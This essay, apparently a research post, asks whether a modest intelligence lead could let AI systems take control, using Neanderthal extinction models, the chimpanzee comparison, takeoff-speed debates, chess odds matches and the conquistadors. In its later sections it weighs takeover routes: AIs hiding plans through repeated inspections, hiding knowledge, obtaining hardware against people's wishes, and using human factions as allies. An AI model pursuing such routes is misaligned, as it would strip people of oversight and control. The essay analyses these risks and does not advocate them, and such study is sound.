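A population of about 230 is enough to keep improving at an easy skill, where α is six times β, but a harder skill, where α is nine times β, requires about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep improving at the easy skill while slowly losing the hard one, even if its members were as intelligent as anyone else. N includes only people whom learners can observe, so isolation has the same effect as a fall in numbers.

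Henrich used the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas separated the island from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had one of the simplest sets of tools that anthropologists have recorded, with no bone tools, fish hooks or fitted winter clothing. Archaeologists have found older bone tools on the island, but these disappear from the record by about 3,500 years ago, around the time the islanders stopped eating scaly fish. Henrich argues that the islanders had become too few and too isolated to maintain their most difficult techniques.

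Critics doubt both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends mainly on their environment, and that the Tasmanians had the technology they needed. Giving up fish might have been a sensible choice on an island with plenty of seals and shellfish. The philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the model links population to technology only under implausible conditions. For instance, the model assumes that everyone can identify and copy the most skilled person, but children in small societies learn much from their parents.

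Comparisons between other societies give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools that ten Pacific island societies used around the time of European contact. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But Mark Collard and his colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of going hungry predicted the complexity of tools better than population did.

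Experiments can at least hold the environment constant. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) asked groups of 2 to 16 people to make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. Group size therefore matters under some conditions, and Tasmania is a plausible but disputed example, though the evidence there concerns only a few lost techniques.

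Chimpanzees may show a similar pattern. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared genetic and behavioural records from study sites across Africa. They found that populations with the most complex toolsets tended to be genetically linked, which would make sense if migrating females had carried techniques between groups. The evidence is indirect because genes can show only that animals moved, not what they taught.

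### 300,000 years

Humans had human brains long before they dominated the planet. The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. People began to farm about 12,000 years ago, so for about 96% of that time they lived by hunting and gathering. The first writing is a little over 5,000 years old.

Estimates of the world's population when farming began vary widely, but most lie between one and ten million. That is 3 to 60 times the number of chimpanzees alive today. Humans now outnumber chimpanzees by at least 28,000 to one. Almost all of the difference in numbers therefore arose in the last 4% of our species' existence, and nobody has found a change in the brain during that period that could account for it.

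The human skull kept changing during the earlier period. The people of Jebel Irhoud had faces much like ours and brains of similar volume, but their skulls were longer and lower. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz (2018) found that the rounded shape of the modern braincase developed gradually and reached its present range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Fossils don't show how the brain worked or when people first had full language. Some biological improvement could therefore have happened quite late, but even 35,000 years ago is more than 20,000 years before farming began.

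Human influence began before farming. Hunter-gatherers had settled Australia by about 50,000 years ago and the Americas by about 15,000 years ago. Many large animals died out after people arrived, though researchers still disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed. Dominance came about 3,000 years before farming if it means living on every continent except Antarctica, but after farming began if it means numbers or control of the landscape. By either definition, it came long after our species appeared.

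### A smaller gap

Neanderthals are a much closer comparison than chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated from ours perhaps 600,000 years ago, about a tenth as long ago as the split with chimpanzees. Their brains were at least as large as ours on average, though their skulls were longer and lower. They made stone-tipped spears, used birch-bark glue, controlled fire and hunted large animals.

Archaeologists used to attribute the Neanderthals' disappearance to supposed shortcomings in their weapons, diet, language and symbolic behaviour. Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks (2014) reviewed these claims and found that the archaeological record supported none of them. One problem was that earlier writers had compared Neanderthals with later modern humans instead of those alive at the same time. By that method, people of the 18th century would look less intelligent than those of the 21st. Any difference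 between the two kinds of human was too small to show clearly in what they left behind, though the review didn't prove that they were equal.

Modern humans had reached Germany by about 45,000 years ago, and Neanderthals had disappeared from Europe by about 40,000 years ago. The two therefore shared the continent for around 5,000 years, though not always the same areas. They also had children together, so some of the Neanderthal population merged with ours. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa have inherited about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. A man who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back.

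### Models of the disappearance

The climate scientist Axel Timmermann supports the idea that modern humans outcompeted Neanderthals. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), he simulated both populations as they spread across Eurasia, competed for food, interbred and responded to a changing climate. He weakened or removed one cause at a time, and found that neither sudden climate changes nor interbreeding had enough effect to explain the extinction. The simulated Neanderthals disappeared at about the right time and in the right places only if modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

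In this model, modern humans need a substantial advantage to replace Neanderthals, but not necessarily a mental one. Timmermann mentioned better hunting techniques, resistance to disease and higher fertility as possibilities, and his equations can't distinguish between them. He chose the size of the advantage to make the simulation match the archaeological dates, so the result doesn't independently measure how much better modern humans were. It is still good evidence that climate alone was not enough to drive Neanderthals extinct.

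In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Vaesen, Fulco Scherjon and colleagues asked whether Neanderthals might have died out without any competition. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people for 10,000 years, using birth and death rates based on living hunter-gatherers. Inbreeding alone eliminated only the smallest population. Allee effects are the difficulties that arise because a population is small, such as trouble finding a mate. When the researchers assumed that no more than a quarter of women gave birth in a given year, these effects could eliminate populations of up to 1,000. When they added inbreeding and random changes in births, deaths and the sex ratio, even the largest population could disappear.

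This explanation doesn't require modern humans to have had any superior ability. Vaesen and colleagues wrote that Neanderthals would have faced a considerable risk of extinction even if they had been mentally and socially identical to modern humans. But Neanderthals had survived in small groups for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if bad luck alone had wiped them all out just after modern humans arrived. Modern humans could have tipped them into extinction by occupying the land between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another, which would not have required greater intelligence either.

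In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*, Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) offer an explanation that doesn't rely on coincidence or assume modern humans had an advantage. Their model treats bands of Neanderthals and modern humans as exactly equal. Bands die out at random, and other randomly chosen bands expand into the space. The only asymmetry is that modern humans keep migrating from a larger population in Africa.

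A simplified example shows why this is enough. Suppose a single modern band arrives in a Neanderthal region that has room for 100 bands. If no band has an advantage, the chance that the modern band's descendants will eventually fill the region is 1%. Usually they die out, leaving only Neanderthals again. But if modern bands keep arriving, and no Neanderthals arrive from elsewhere, modern humans will eventually take over the region. The chance that at least one band has succeeded is 63% after 100 separate attempts and 95% after 300.

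Kolodny and Feldman offered this as a baseline for testing other explanations, and didn't claim that modern humans had no advantage. Their explanation requires a larger population in Africa, which could have had an environmental cause. It also fits the fact that modern humans lived in the Levant about 100,000 years ago without replacing the Neanderthals, who later reoccupied the region. This failure needs explaining if modern humans were always superior. Supporters of a competitive advantage can answer that later modern humans had developed better techniques or social networks in the meantime.

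An advantage of that kind might have been small at first. William Gilpin, Feldman and Kenichi Aoki (2016) modelled competition between two populations in which numbers and culture affect each other. A larger population can sustain a higher level of culture (what its members know how to do), which helps it take resources from its rival and grow further. In their model, a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population of equal mental ability if it started with a large enough lead in culture.

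## What the comparison with other species implies for a modest lead

People who think a modest lead would be enough for a singularity often argue from chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a tentative post on LessWrong, describes humans as "a bit like chimps but substantially smarter" and observes that humans nevertheless control the future of life on Earth, including the chimpanzees' future. The full argument has four steps:

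1. Humans and chimpanzees differ only slightly in biology.
2. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have no say in it.
3. The biological difference gave humans this control.
4. A machine that surpassed humans by a similarly small step could therefore gain similar control over them.

Hardly anyone disputes the second step. Whether the others hold depends on what "small" means and on how humans gained that control. Writers who agree on most of the facts about chimpanzees draw very different conclusions from them.

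### Modest changes to a brain

Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that fairly modest changes to the brain brought humans very large returns. He thought size explained little of this, although a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Organs can grow quickly when natural selection favours it, so if a bigger brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have reached human intelligence much sooner. He attributed most of the gains to better algorithms, meaning the methods a brain uses to process information.

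Evolution had time for only a limited number of such improvements. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. Spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, a mutation has about a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations to do it. If about 240,000 generations separate us from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees, there was time for some 270 such mutations one after another. Many more could have spread at the same time, but only if they didn't depend on each other. Yudkowsky thought this explained why a human brain still looks like a large chimpanzee brain instead of a new organ.

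He also found no sign that later improvements had been harder than earlier ones. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the increasing energy it required. The later stages of human evolution also did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones, though Yudkowsky admitted that progress in intelligence was hard to measure from fossils.

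He offered this as evidence for an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that if blind selection could make steady gains all the way to human level, machines able to redesign themselves should gain faster and faster. But someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept the first part of the argument, that a limited set of changes to a primate brain was followed by an enormous gain in what primates could do. One further set of changes might bring another such gain.

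It is less clear that the changes were modest. Yudkowsky accepted that selection for intelligence probably became stronger as our ancestors relied on it more. If selection became much stronger, intelligence may have improved a great deal in a short time, and humans would be vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees. In that case a large change brought large returns, and we can learn little from the comparison about the returns from small changes.

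### Language and accumulated knowledge

Hanson and Henrich attribute most of humans' lead over other species to culture. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a long debate about intelligence explosions, thinks humans pulled ahead when they became able to copy one another's innovations and build on them. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson also expects AI to speed up growth gradually, because no single system would add much to an economy of seven billion people, though Yudkowsky notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed this.

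Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, applies the cultural explanation to machines. He describes the difference between chimpanzees and humans as a step from zero to one, because only humans have symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. "Zero" is a little too strong, since there is evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others what they fail to invent themselves. But if he is roughly right, AIs can't get ahead of humans by taking the same step, because humans already have language and accumulated knowledge, and AIs trained on human writing start with both. For example, an AI could refine biology, but it couldn't be the first to discover evolution by natural selection.

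Vinding quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who argues that if history ever contained a singularity, it was the arrival of complex symbolic reasoning. Naam thinks we can understand more about what might happen 10 million years from now than humans who lived before symbolic reasoning could have understood about what lay a few tens of thousands of years ahead of them. This is plausible for the limits physics sets on distant civilisations, but much less so for governments or wages, even twenty years ahead.

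Yudkowsky had anticipated the claim that the big gains are all in the past. He was willing to believe that humans had crossed important thresholds, but doubted that such a young species had crossed all of them, or had gone far beyond the ones it had crossed. Humans can talk, for instance, but can't transfer a complete skill from one brain to another. He also questioned whether accumulating knowledge was a single threshold, since the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than writing or speech.

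He also gave the best answer to his own objection. Suppose a population's achievements depend on how much of its members' thinking they can combine. A thousand individuals who each pass on 1% of their work accumulate the equivalent of ten people's work, which is more than any member of a species without culture can do alone. If they passed on everything, they would accumulate a thousand people's work. But a hundred million people who each pass on only 1% accumulate a million people's work. So a small group with perfect communication might easily outdo isolated animals and still achieve less than a large civilisation that communicates badly. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to settle the question from records of past growth.

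Henrich restated the cultural explanation in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. He said that the modern humans who spread across Eurasia might have been less able as individuals than the larger-brained Neanderthals, but DNA suggests that the modern humans belonged to larger populations. Stranded European explorers starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years, because they lacked the foragers' knowledge. The explorers are better evidence than his point about brains, which is weak because he also put the correlation between brain size and IQ at only about 0.24.

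Patel answered that AIs might have the advantage that Henrich considered decisive. They could copy everything they know, communicate without speech and grow in number without limit, until people were like the isolated Tasmanians. Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand what he calls the collective brain, but had no strong opinion on how far this would go. He worried that a uniform population of AIs would lack the chance meetings, copying mistakes and outside shocks that have often produced new ideas.

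His own model of skill shows why both men could be right. In the model, a population loses an amount α of skill in each generation through poor copying and gains skill from variation β among its learners. For a hard skill, where α is nine times β, perfect copying would help as much as multiplying the number of learners by e^9, or about 8,100. But if the copies never differed, β would also fall to zero and skill would stop improving. Patel proposed running many different AI teams and copying the best, and Henrich accepted that keeping lots of variants might solve the problem.

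On this account, a modest lead in the quality of a single mind would matter little. A lead in numbers, communication or accurate copying could matter a great deal, although a large population would need organisation. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions turn a mindless mob into a wise crowd. AIs would have to build similar institutions or use ours.

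It is also hard to infer what caused the human takeoff from the abilities of people alive today. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that human genes kept evolving for roughly ten thousand generations in a world that culture had already changed. Children's talent for learning from others might therefore be a result of the takeoff as well as, or instead of, its cause, and experiments comparing toddlers with apes can't distinguish these possibilities.

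### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano doubts that the chimpanzee comparison tells us much about AI. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he observed that natural selection had not mainly favoured chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or passing on culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, and evolution could have gone millions of years without making those changes. Once selection began to favour such abilities, they could improve very quickly.

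AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, with no equivalent of the leap from chimpanzees to humans. He thought that before anyone built an incredibly capable AI, someone would build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. His test was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Ngo noted that even a four-year doubling is much faster growth than any mainstream forecast.

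Ngo considered three possible reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced culture, and gave a rough probability that each was the most important:

- Culture isn't very useful to an animal with weaker general and social skills (40%).
- Selection doesn't directly favour it in such an animal (45%).
- It is too complex for such an animal to acquire (15%).

The second fits Christiano's argument best. The first would allow a sudden rise even if designers were aiming for usefulness all along. Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's work on how accurately animals copy one another. If each copy of a skill has a 90% chance of success, the skill is copied about ten times before it is lost. At 95% it is copied about twenty times, and at 99% about a hundred. Small improvements in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable, and small improvements in AI might have similar effects.

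A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* replied that simple changes must have been possible, or humans could hardly have evolved, and that what matters is whether AI designers would miss similar ones. Ngo thought they might, giving only a 30% chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. He recalled that AI researchers had dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work, much as selection for survival also gave humans the ability to do mathematics.

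Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky objected that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. He added that selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans had produced a brain that could eventually build a nuclear power station. He took this as proof that a small change in design can take a mind from narrow abilities to very broad ones, whether or not anyone is aiming for them. He accepted that AI systems might follow a smoother path, because training lets them absorb shallow patterns from huge amounts of data, but he saw no reason to assume they would.

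Language models have since become widely useful while still lacking some ordinary human abilities. This favours Christiano's view of the early stages, though it doesn't rule out a later jump.

Their disagreement affects how much people could learn from experience with a modest lead. If Christiano is right, the first machines to surpass people will do so only slightly, and people will see what a small lead does before they face a larger one. If Yudkowsky is right, two systems with nearly the same design could have completely different effects, so experience with the first would be a poor guide to the second.

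### Whether the gap is moderate

In the four-step argument, the human lead counts as small because its biological cause was small. But the difference in ability is what matters to the side that falls behind. Chimpanzees can't represent the number thirty-seven, to use Yudkowsky's example, and they certainly can't understand why people clear a forest. If engineers made a small change to a machine that gave it as large an advantage over us, its lead would be enormous even though the cause was small. We can infer from the chimpanzee case only that such leads are possible, not what a modest one would do.

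Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence has the same difficulty. He observes that we normally think of intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein, because those are the minds we meet. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he places the idiot and Einstein close together. Vinding quotes an illustrative version in which Einstein scores 100, an average person 98, the village idiot 90, a chimpanzee 60 and a rat 30. A machine as far above Einstein as the average person is above a chimpanzee would score 138. Its lead over Einstein would be almost four times the gap between Einstein and the village idiot, which is not modest by human standards.

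Vinding doubts that the human range is so narrow. In chess, a beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and he cites estimates that a perfect player would reach about 3,600. That puts the best human about 2,600 points above the beginner and only about 700 below perfection. Computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Vinding accepts that chess is a limited game and may not represent other abilities. But his figures also imply that a lead covering a small part of the scale is enough to win almost every game, since a player who trails by 700 points can expect to score less than 2% of the points.

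Two other comparisons come closer to a modest lead than chimpanzees do.

| Comparison | Mental difference | Outcome for the less advantaged side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | Only humans have full language and open-ended culture | Survives under human control, outnumbered at least 28,000 to one |
| Modern humans and Neanderthals | None that archaeologists have clearly shown | Disappeared from Europe after about 5,000 years of overlap, partly by merging |
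| Living humans of differing ability | Large in particular skills, with language and culture in common | Lives in the same societies and can use what the most able discover |

The variation in intelligence among living humans is a good model for one machine that thinks somewhat better than we do. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann's brain was less than twice the average size, yet his scientific output was far more than twice the average person's. He didn't gain control of his contemporaries, who could read his papers and build on them. But he had only one lifetime, and no one could copy him.

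Of the three comparisons, the one with Neanderthals best fits a population of machines. Modern humans had at most a limited advantage, yet the Neanderthals disappeared. Migration or larger numbers could have been enough to cause this, so the advantage may have had nothing to do with intelligence, which weakens the comparison.

Henrich's examples from later periods strengthen that doubt. The Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland with dog sleds, boats, bows and customs that kept distant groups in contact. They displaced the Dorset people, who had lost some technology after they scattered and stopped meeting. In Australia, a new form of social organisation accompanied an expansion that began about 6,000 years ago and eventually covered seven-eighths of the continent. Henrich attributes both expansions to technology and social organisation, without supposing that the newcomers had better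 brains.

Any forecast the Dorset had made from their earlier way of life would have failed once the Inuit arrived. A limited advantage can therefore make forecasts fail by changing who controls a territory. But the Inuit were people like the Dorset, so the cause would not have been ideas the Dorset were unable to understand.

### Growth from a fixed difference

The chimpanzee comparison is a problem for both sides of the dispute about growth. Humans had modern brains long before they began to farm, so a fixed lead over chimpanzees did not immediately give them control. They first had to accumulate tools and knowledge and grow in number. Vinding describes this as "recursive self-improvement", because knowledge produced better tools and better tools produced more knowledge. This process accelerated, as the rising rate of population growth shows. The comparison therefore does not prove that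 a static lead is enough, because growth made the human lead effective.

But the outcome doesn't show that growth had to be super-exponential. If there were five million people when farming began 12,000 years ago, steady growth of about 0.06% a year would have produced today's 8.3 billion, and chimpanzees would be just as badly outnumbered. They would also have been badly outnumbered sooner. At that constant rate there would have been about 2.4 billion people 2,000 years ago, roughly ten times the usual estimates, because actual growth was slower for most of the period and much faster at the end. Chimpanzees fell behind because human numbers and knowledge kept growing while theirs did not.

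The comparison therefore supports the view that a fixed advantage in the ability to accumulate knowledge can be enough for control if it has time to work, even when growth is only exponential. Such an advantage falls between a static lead and an intelligence explosion, because the gap in what the two sides can do keeps widening but the brains themselves don't have to improve.

Some writers expect AI to repeat the human acceleration much faster. Evolution produced brains that learn during a lifetime, and human capabilities then rose far faster than genes could change. According to the "sharp left turn" argument, AI training will likewise produce a system that gains abilities much faster than training could add them. Pope rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and there is good reason to doubt it. Before culture existed, most of what an animal learned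 was lost when it died, so our ancestors had a great deal to gain from passing knowledge on. AI developers already train their systems on human writing and can copy a trained system exactly, so AI has some of that gain from the beginning.

### When the comparison would carry over

A machine's lead would most resemble ours over chimpanzees if it came from an ability that people lacked and couldn't learn or borrow. Yudkowsky's candidates include expanding onto new hardware, rewriting one's own code and reasoning through very long sequences of steps without error, none of which a human brain can do. But people can make up part of the difference with ordinary computers, whereas chimpanzees have no tool that helps them follow human plans.

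Without such an ability, AIs would need a lead in numbers, communication or copying, and they would have to keep most of the benefit to themselves. Chimpanzees can't adopt human inventions, but human groups have often learned from rivals with better tools, and people could do the same with AI discoveries they understood. The gap would widen only if AIs produced useful knowledge faster than people could adopt it, or if they hid it.

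How long this would take is uncertain. Modern humans took thousands of years to replace the Neanderthals in Europe, and farming began only about 500 human generations ago. AIs that exchanged knowledge in seconds might complete as many rounds of learning in far less time, unless they had to wait for experiments, factories or people.

Chimpanzees also had no part in making humans, but people choose which AI systems to train, what to reward and how many copies to run. As long as people can enforce those choices, their position is closer to an animal breeder's than a chimpanzee's. A modest lead would put people in the chimpanzees' position only if AIs could obtain their own hardware and energy, and keep increasing in number, after people had decided to stop them.

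## How much a modest lead achieves

To obtain hardware and energy against people's wishes, AIs would have to win many separate contests over money, access to computers, laws and allies. A slight advantage in each contest can make overall victory almost certain or make very little difference, depending on how the contests are connected and what people have more of.

### Small advantages over many contests

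Chess ratings offer a convenient measure of a lead. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 100-point lead mentioned earlier gives an expected score of 0.64, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. If we ignore draws, a 70-point lead is enough to win 60% of games. Nobody could detect such a lead from a single game, but it matters a great deal over a long series.

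| Chance of winning each contest | Chance of winning most of 25 | Most of 101 | Most of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 54% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 69% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 85% | 98% | almost 100% |

The effect can be stronger when the winner takes something from the loser. Suppose two sides hold 100 districts between them and fight over one district at a time until one side holds them all. If the sides are evenly matched, one that starts with a single district wins all 100 only 1% of the time, just as a single band of modern humans would rarely have replaced 99 equally capable Neanderthal bands. If the small side wins 60% of the fights, its chance rises to 33%. If it starts with n districts, its chance is very nearly 1 − (0.4/0.6)^n, which is 87% for five districts and 98% for ten. So a side with a modest lead can start with a tenth of the territory and still expect to take the rest,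 if its lead lasts.

These figures assume that the contests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in another. Real conflicts often break this assumption. Suppose an army wins 80% of its battles in dry weather and 40% in wet weather. If a war is equally likely to be wet or dry throughout, the army has a 60% chance of winning any given battle but only a 51% chance of winning most of 101 battles, because the weather almost always decides which side wins the majority. An epidemic or a powerful ally's decision can have the same effect. The losing side may also learn from its defeats, which reduces the lead.

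Repetition can even work against the stronger side if a single loss is enough to defeat it. An AI that had to hide its plans through ten inspections, with a 90% chance of passing each, would get through all ten only 35% of the time.

### Chess with a piece missing

A lead in skill is less useful if the other side has more resources. In chess, people can measure this trade-off by having the stronger player give odds, which means starting without one of its pieces. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's ideas, specifically for odds games.

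In 2020 another program, Komodo, played a six-game match against the grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights. Smerdon recounts in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he blundered and lost the first game but won the other five. Leela has done much better since then. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela, also playing without a knight, won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. In May 2025, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 at the same odds in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes.

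Humans do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes a match in which a grandmaster named Liang played with an extra knight. In ten games with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, he lost six and won none. He was unbeaten in the other four games. The project concluded that even strong players need longer games to stay competitive.

A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 tested a larger handicap in slow chess. Leela started without a rook and moved at blitz speed, while the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. In every game a human won, the human's move accuracy was at least 97%. In blitz games at the same odds, Leela had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 against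 members of the world's top 50. From these results, the project estimated that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans. It also estimated that in slow chess a human would break even with Leela at a rating of about 2400 with an extra rook, or 2600 with an extra knight. The very best players, rated around 2800, should therefore still win with an extra knight.

Leela's lead over these opponents is large, since the best programs have outplayed every human for two decades, but we can use the project's estimates to work out roughly what a smaller lead would be worth. The project values a missing knight at 3 pawns and a missing rook at about 4, so one more pawn lowers the break-even rating by 200 points. At that rate, a 100-point lead makes up for only half a pawn. This is a crude calculation because both break-even points are round numbers and small handicaps may work differently,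 but it suggests that a modest lead could overcome only a small disadvantage in resources.

People can also improve against a stronger opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters tried and failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, had a losing record on his first day but eventually won by 20 points to 14. He said that practising against Leela at full queen odds had helped him.

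Outside chess, too, a lead in skill probably matters most when time is short, as it is in blitz. It would probably help a company with an hour to respond to a cyberattack more than a government with a year to consider a law. But chess leaves out an important resource, the ability to persuade people on the other side to switch.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes defeated much larger ones, partly by recruiting allies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early 16th century. Kokotajlo wanted to challenge the assumption that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined.

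Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost control of the capital, then returned in 1521 and captured it with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had largely carried out his plan to control the ocean's trade.

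Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans had better technology and more experience of this kind of conquest, but that their advantage wasn't overwhelming. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks an AI might need only a similar advantage in technology and cunning. He also suggests that a takeover might look like a war between groups of people rather than between people and robots. People who took advice from AIs might defeat people who didn't, and then find that their advisers had become the real rulers.

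In the comments, Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason the Incas were defeated. Smallpox reached them before Pizarro did. It killed their emperor in about 1526 and then his heir, which led to a civil war between two of the emperor's other sons. Barnett said the disease killed 60–90% of the Incas within a few years. He added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late 19th century. He thought a society that had lost so many people could barely function, so its defeat is weak evidence of what a small advantage can do.

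Kokotajlo replied that even after losing 90% of their people, the Incas and Aztecs would still have far outnumbered the invaders. He also thought that the death toll at the time was closer to half, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had made his main alliance. Disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. After reading several histories, Kokotajlo wrote in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

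His replies show that disease can't be the whole explanation, but another objection is harder to answer. A commenter quoted a military historian who thinks that horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations put European armies thousands of years ahead of American ones. The historian also described Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If the historian is right, the Europeans had a large military lead despite their small share of the world's wealth and people.

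Cortés's allies complicate the comparison further. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, only about 1% of his army was Spanish. Many of the others had their own reasons to overthrow the Aztecs, so this was also a war among Mexican states that Cortés turned to his advantage. An AI might find human factions just as willing to use it against their rivals, as Karnofsky assumes in his argument about human allies. However, an AI's potential allies could learn from the example of Cortés, which his own most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, did not have.

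The conquistadors had some notable failures, although Kokotajlo defended his choice of cases by arguing that they had few. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Albuquerque himself failed to take the port of Aden in 1513. A small force that must win every major encounter will often fail, even if it is likely to win each one.

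Like the Dorset, people in the Aztec capital could not have foreseen from their own past who would soon rule them. The conquest took about two years, at a time when the world economy was growing very slowly, so it did not depend on super-exponential growth. But the Spanish advantage was probably not modest.

### Power and the slow spread of inventions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people who worry about superintelligence focus on intelligence when they should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that humans became powerful by using tools, and that AI is another tool. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They expect that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that directing AI will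 become a growing part of human work (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

This argument works only while the people in charge contribute something. In chess, a grandmaster who works with a top program adds little to its play, and would probably make it worse by overruling it often. People can still have power over the program because they own the computer it runs on. Kokotajlo's cases were meant to raise the question of whether people would keep that power over AIs that run companies or armies, and the distinction between intelligence and power doesn't answer it.

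Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about timing is stronger. They use "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and mean that an invention has to pass through several stages before it changes the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, separates new methods, the products that companies build with them, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and institutions. Language models are a method, for example, and a code editor that uses one is a product. An improvement in a model may take years to have much effect if the later stages are slow. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

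The development of AI itself may also have to wait for the outside world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarised his reasoning. A self-driving car has to drive in real traffic to fail and learn from its failures, which takes time, and many people don't want to be on the road while it learns. The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* makes a similar point about science and uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. It argues that no mind could work out how cells age by reading everything published so far, because the necessary experiments haven't been done yet. For much the same reason, More had expected a surge instead of a singularity.

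*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but they could still be right about how slowly inventions spread.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and programmers do it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77%, of the original time. Programmers can then produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only 56% more.

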